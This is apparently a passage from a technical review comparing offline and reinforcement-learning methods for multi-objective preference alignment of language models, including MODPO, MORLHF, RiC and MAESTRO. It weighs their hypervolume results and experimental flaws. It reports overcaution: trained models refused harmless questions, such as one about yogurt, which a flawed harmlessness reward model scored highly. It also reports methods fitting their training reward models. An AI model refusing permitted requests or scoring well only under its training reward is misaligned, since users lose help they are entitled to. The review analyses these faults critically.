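Zhou and colleagues also compared MODPO with best-of-$n$, whose KL divergence from the reference model is approximately $\log n - (n-1)/n$. They chose $n$ to match MODPO's average divergence. At $\beta = 0.5$ this gave $n = 64$, so MODPO's average divergence was about 3.2. At $\beta = 0.1$ the matching $n$ was too large to run, so they stopped at 128, where the divergence is only 3.9. Best-of-$n$ therefore had a smaller KL budget than MODPO there.

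A second test used the original human labels at $\beta = 0.1$. GPT-4 judged only harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged only helpfulness, because GPT-4's content policy ruled out rating helpful answers to dangerous requests. MODPO again had the better front, measured by win rate against the starting model. This result is the strongest evidence in the paper because neither method had trained on the judges' scores, although GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards.

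All of these results are harder to interpret because of how the fronts were drawn. Zhou and colleagues tested each model every tenth of an epoch until it converged, then plotted only the results on a front. If each run lasted two epochs, six weightings would produce 120 candidates, and with 500 test prompts, some would reach the front by luck. The same selection was applied to both methods, but it favors whichever has more checkpoints or more erratic results. It also hides how often a given weighting produced a poor model. The paper reports no hypervolumes, so readers can judge the size of MODPO's lead only from the plots.

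### MODPO on long-form answers

The question-answering experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on part of QA-Feedback. MODPO beat MORLHF on all three pairs of objectives, at similar KL divergences and with $\beta = 0.5$:

| Objective paired with overall preference | Type of reward | MODPO's lead over MORLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence | Larger |
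| Factuality | +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence | Larger |
| Completeness | One continuous score | Smaller |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the stepwise rewards for relevance and factuality made PPO's gradients noisier when combined with a continuous preference reward. MODPO uses these rewards only as fixed margins for recorded pairs. That would explain why MODPO's lead was smaller for completeness, but not why it still led there.

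MODPO also outperformed MORLHF with three objectives. When the objectives were relevance, factuality and completeness, MODPO used random labels and its fronts dominated MORLHF's. It also had a large lead when the objectives were relevance, factuality and overall preference.

These experiments scored outputs with the same rewards used in training. This should have helped MORLHF, because PPO maximized the preference model's score directly, while MODPO learned preferences from the recorded pairs and never used that model. By the argument above, where MODPO scored higher at an equal KL divergence, PPO had failed to maximize its own objective. This supports the claim that MODPO is easier to train than PPO, but it is weak evidence that MODPO can match a well-tuned reinforcement learning run.

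The best-of-$n$ results support the same interpretation. Best-of-$n$ picks answers using the same reward models used for evaluation, so Zhou and colleagues kept it out of the main comparison. It scored far above both trained methods, which shows that much higher scores were possible, though perhaps at a greater KL divergence.

### Where recorded responses fall short

An offline loss depends only on how likely the policy is to produce the recorded responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the reference model gives with equal probability. The data compare only two of them, complying and refusing, and the labels imply that refusing should be twice as likely. Both of these policies minimize the DPO loss:

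| Policy | Complies | Refuses | Gives the unrecorded response | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.04 |
| B | 2% | 4% | 94% | 0.83 |

Policy B has the same loss as policy A whether the unrecorded response is lawful help, which would make B excellent, or gibberish, which would make it useless. The derivation of DPO includes a KL penalty, but training never measures the divergence on newly generated responses. How the network generalizes therefore determines which policy training produces. MODPO has the same weakness, because its margins also apply only to recorded pairs.

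PPO with a reward model has a unique target. If the reward model rates the unrecorded response as highly as a refusal, that target is policy A. But the reward model wasn't trained on that response either. If it overrates the response by one point and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy gives that response 83% of the time. PPO then produces the response often during training, so a developer can notice the problem, label some examples and correct the reward model. With offline training, someone notices the problem only when testing the finished model.

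Conflicting objectives make gaps in the data more likely. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 responses. To push the middle of the front outward, a developer wants responses in the top tenth on both helpfulness and harmlessness. If the two rewards were independent, about 200 responses would qualify. If they were normally distributed with a correlation near −0.67, as one 2026 study measured on BeaverTails prompts, one or two would qualify.

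PPO samples these responses just as rarely at first, but when it reinforces a slightly better compromise, that compromise becomes more common in later batches. An offline method can move in the same direction only as far as the network extrapolates from the recorded pairs.

### DPO and PPO before 2026

Early evidence did not clearly favor DPO or PPO. DPO did slightly better than PPO on summaries in Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 tests. In Wang, Dong and colleagues' 2024 tests, PPO and iterative DPO each scored higher on two of the four benchmarks. But iterative DPO generates new responses between training rounds, so the 2024 tests compared two online methods.

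In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues separated the effect of the loss from the effect of the source of the responses. On AlpacaEval, DPO scored below GRPO when trained offline and above it when trained online, so the shortfall came from the recorded responses, not the loss. Comparisons between MODPO and MORLHF change both the loss and the source of the responses, so they cannot show which one matters.

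Liang and colleagues' 2025 results fit Zhou and colleagues' explanation for MORLHF's lead on harmlessness. Their reinforcement learning models scored higher for harmlessness than their DPO-based models but also refused about a fifth of harmless factual questions, so some of the lead came from a tendency to refuse.

### RiC against MORLHF in other hands

The most useful independent comparisons with reinforcement learning are reruns of RiC, which adds a little online sampling to supervised fine-tuning. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, RiC beat MORLHF on every pair of objectives.

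He and colleagues ran RiC, MORLHF and rewarded soups alongside MOC, their own single-model PPO method. All the runs used Llama-2 7B and prompts from HH-RLHF. The hypervolumes were:

| Method | Humor and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 6.10 | 8.91 |
| MORLHF | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| RiC | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 |

RiC and MORLHF are nearly tied, but MORLHF had only five weightings and the other methods had eleven. On the quarter-circle front above, that difference alone accounted for an 11% gap, so RiC's 2% lead on harmlessness and helpfulness could easily become a deficit if both methods had the same number of weightings. The size of the effect depends on the shape of the front and the reference point.

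MOC's 13% lead over MORLHF on the same pair could also come mostly from the extra weightings, but its lead on humor and helpfulness is far too large for them to explain most of it. MORLHF trains a separate model for each weighting, so at the optimum a shared model could not get more weighted reward at the same KL divergence. Either the MORLHF runs stopped well short of their optimum or MOC moved much further from the reference model. Either way, an offline method that only matches this MORLHF baseline falls far short of what reinforcement learning can reach on these rewards.

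RiC's models also followed the order of the weights less closely. He and colleagues ranked each method's models by the balance of their two rewards and compared this ranking with the order of the weights using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match. RiC scored 0.78 on humor and helpfulness, so about six of the 55 pairs of weightings were in the wrong order. Rewarded soups and MOC ordered all 55 pairs correctly on the same two rewards.

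### How MAESTRO chooses weightings

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, also use PPO to train one model for all weightings. Their method, MAESTRO, puts the weights in the prompt as percentages, followed by a description of each objective. Unlike COS-DPO and Panacea, it does not draw weightings from a distribution fixed in advance. It learns a Dirichlet distribution that concentrates on the weightings where the model currently does worst:

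$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\big[J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Here $J_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the average weighted reward when the model receives the weights $\mathbf{w}$. Training on a fixed distribution of weights can neglect a small group of difficult weightings. Suppose they make up 20% of the draws. A change that gains one point on the other 80% and loses one point on the difficult ones raises the average by 0.6 but makes the worst result worse.

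Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw eight prompts, each with its own weighting, and generate and score a response to each.
2. Replace each reward with a smoothed rank within the batch, between 0 and 1, so that an objective with large scores does not dominate. The weighted sum of these ranks is $R_j$ for response $j$.
3. Compute, for each objective $i$,

$$g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j - \bar R)\big(\log w_{j,i} - \mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big), \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}$$

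4. Draw weightings for 64 new prompts from the updated distribution and run a PPO update on the original weighted rewards.

If responses with a high weight on objective $i$ did worse than average, $g_i$ is negative and $\alpha_i$ grows, so training draws high weights on objective $i$ more often. With eight responses per update, each estimate is noisy.

The method favors weightings with low reward, even where the model has no room to improve. On the quarter-circle front, the highest attainable weighted reward is 1 when all the weight is on one objective and 0.71 at equal weights. Even a perfect model would score lowest at equal weights, so the distribution would keep moving toward equal weights although no improvement was possible there. Comparing each result with the best attainable one would avoid this, but the best attainable result is unknown during training.

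An ablation on HH-RLHF compared three fixed distributions over the weights. The one concentrated on balanced weights was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humor and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs without the developer having to choose a distribution.

### MAESTRO's fronts

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with five methods on Llama-2 7B. The table shows hypervolumes averaged over five seeds, using BeaverTails prompts for the two chat pairs and Reddit posts for the summaries. Bone Soups, a variant of rewarded soups, merges models trained on uneven mixtures of the rewards.

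| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humor and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

RiC's hypervolume is 38% below MAESTRO's on harmlessness and helpfulness, and 49% below on humor and helpfulness. It also trails rewarded soups on both pairs, which reverses the order Yang and colleagues reported. On summaries, RiC is well ahead of rewarded soups and 11% behind MAESTRO. MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups on summaries is smaller than the variation between seeds.

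Lee and colleagues leave MORLHF, the fifth baseline, out of their hypervolume results and compare it with MAESTRO only in plots, where MAESTRO matches or exceeds it. Repeating all eleven MORLHF runs with five seeds would have taken about 510 GPU hours. As with MOC, if a shared model exceeds MORLHF, this indicates either that the separate MORLHF runs were not at their optimum or that the two methods moved different distances from the reference model. The plots show rewards but not these distances. A further test suggests that distance matters, since MAESTRO's fronts improved when Lee and colleagues relaxed its KL penalty and raised its target divergence.

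Lee and colleagues also rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, while RiC's front fell far behind those of the reinforcement learning methods. Lee and colleagues suggest that RiC had fitted the particular reward models whose scores appear in its prompts. This is a notable result against supervised training on scores, because PPO searches for high scores and might have been expected to suffer more from a change of reward model. The result does not extend to MODPO or other DPO-style methods, which learn from comparisons.

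Scoring with the new judges also revealed a fault in the original harmlessness model for HH-RLHF. Models trained with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, while the held-out model gave them low ones. All the methods had this problem, so half of each HH-RLHF front scored well only under the reward model used in training.

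MAESTRO's comparison leaves out the offline methods MODPO, DPO soups and loss weighting. The only DPO method Lee and colleagues tried was MO-ODPO, which samples responses online. They reimplemented it and searched over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and weighting distributions, but its fronts stayed collapsed, and different weightings gave similar results. Gupta and colleagues had reported a wide front for MO-ODPO with a larger model and full fine-tuning, and Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their setting.

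Their explanation is that MO-ODPO's labels record only which of two responses has the higher weighted reward. If one response is better on every objective, the label is the same at every weighting, and the model can't learn anything about the weights from that pair. But in their measurements, the two reward models ranked about three quarters of BeaverTails response pairs in opposite orders. If the pairs that MO-ODPO sampled were similar, the weights could change the label for many of them, so something else probably contributed.

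MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours to train, compared with 20.1 for RiC and 101.9 for eleven MORLHF runs. The totals for MORLHF and for the two runs behind rewarded soups both come to 9.27 hours per run, with no time left over for a shared step, so they appear to exclude the supervised fine-tuning that comes before PPO. RiC's total presumably includes its own fine-tuning, which has the same number of steps. The figures therefore overstate MAESTRO's advantage over RiC, but MAESTRO still learned all eleven weightings in no more time than an ordinary PPO run takes to learn one.

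### When there is little to trade off

To measure how strongly two objectives conflict, Lee and colleagues scored responses from the fine-tuned model before any preference training. They counted how often the two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated rewards would agree on 50% of pairs, and lower agreement means stronger conflict.

| Dataset | Objectives | Agreement | Rank correlation |
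|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails | Humor and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF | Humor and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Reddit summaries | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |
| Reddit summaries | DeBERTa preference score and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.19 |

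On the last pair, which uses a different reward model for overall preference, MAESTRO's front collapsed to a single point, with the model giving nearly identical summaries at every weighting. MORLHF's separately trained models spread out only slightly. Lee and colleagues conclude that the two rewards are almost independent and so leave little to trade off.

Weak correlation cannot fully explain the collapse of MAESTRO's front, because the front did not collapse on the other summary pair, which has almost the same agreement and correlation. Theory also predicts a wider front. For normally distributed rewards with equal spread and a fixed $\beta$, the distance between the ends of the front is proportional to one minus the correlation, so raising the correlation from −0.66 to −0.19 would shorten it by less than a third.

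A more likely reason is that the same summaries score highest on both rewards. Measuring how well the rewards agree on typical responses does not show whether this is the case. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, for example, copying passages from the source satisfied both factuality and completeness. If a strategy like this scores highest on both rewards, optimizing any weighting of the two leads to it.

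On pairs like this, a method that ignores the weights does as well as one that follows them. Comparisons between offline training and reinforcement learning are therefore more informative on harmlessness and helpfulness than on summaries, where RiC came closest to MAESTRO.

### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the comparisons between reinforcement learning and methods that rely mainly on recorded data. In every case, the team that proposed one of the methods also ran the baselines.

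| Methods | Model | Objectives | Judge | Result | Who ran the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO and MORLHF | Alpaca-7B | Helpfulness, harmlessness; relabeled data | The reward models that made the labels | MODPO at least equal; MORLHF slightly ahead on harmlessness | Zhou and colleagues |
| MODPO and MORLHF | Alpaca-7B | Helpfulness, harmlessness; human labels | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | MODPO ahead | Zhou and colleagues |
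| MODPO and MORLHF | Llama 7B | Two or three qualities of long answers | Training rewards | MODPO ahead on every combination | Zhou and colleagues |
| RiC and MORLHF | Llama-2 7B | Four pairs, chat and summaries | Training rewards | RiC ahead on all four | Yang and colleagues |
| DPO-based methods and two reinforcement learning methods | Llama-3.1-8B | Helpfulness, harmlessness | GPT-4o | Harmlessness 6.5 and 8.0 against 8.4 and 8.6 | Liang and colleagues |
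| RiC and MORLHF | Llama-2 7B | Harmlessness, helpfulness | Reward models | Hypervolume 9.26 against 9.05, with more weightings for RiC | He and colleagues |
| RiC and MOC | Llama-2 7B | Harmlessness, helpfulness | Reward models | Hypervolume 9.26 against 10.22 | He and colleagues |
| RiC and MAESTRO | Llama-2 7B | Harmlessness, helpfulness | Training rewards, then held-out reward models | Hypervolume 6.60 against 10.59; RiC further behind with held-out judges | Lee and colleagues |

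Different papers use different reference points to calculate hypervolume, so only figures within a row are comparable. Most of the models have 7 billion parameters and are built on an old base model, from 2023.

This comparison excludes RACO and MOPO because their experiments include no reinforcement learning on a weighted sum. Chen and colleagues compared RACO only with fully offline methods that produce a front. For MOPO, Agnihotri and colleagues relied on an earlier result in which RiC outperformed MORLHF. Since the reruns by He and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, we can no longer infer that a method that outperforms RiC also outperforms reinforcement learning.
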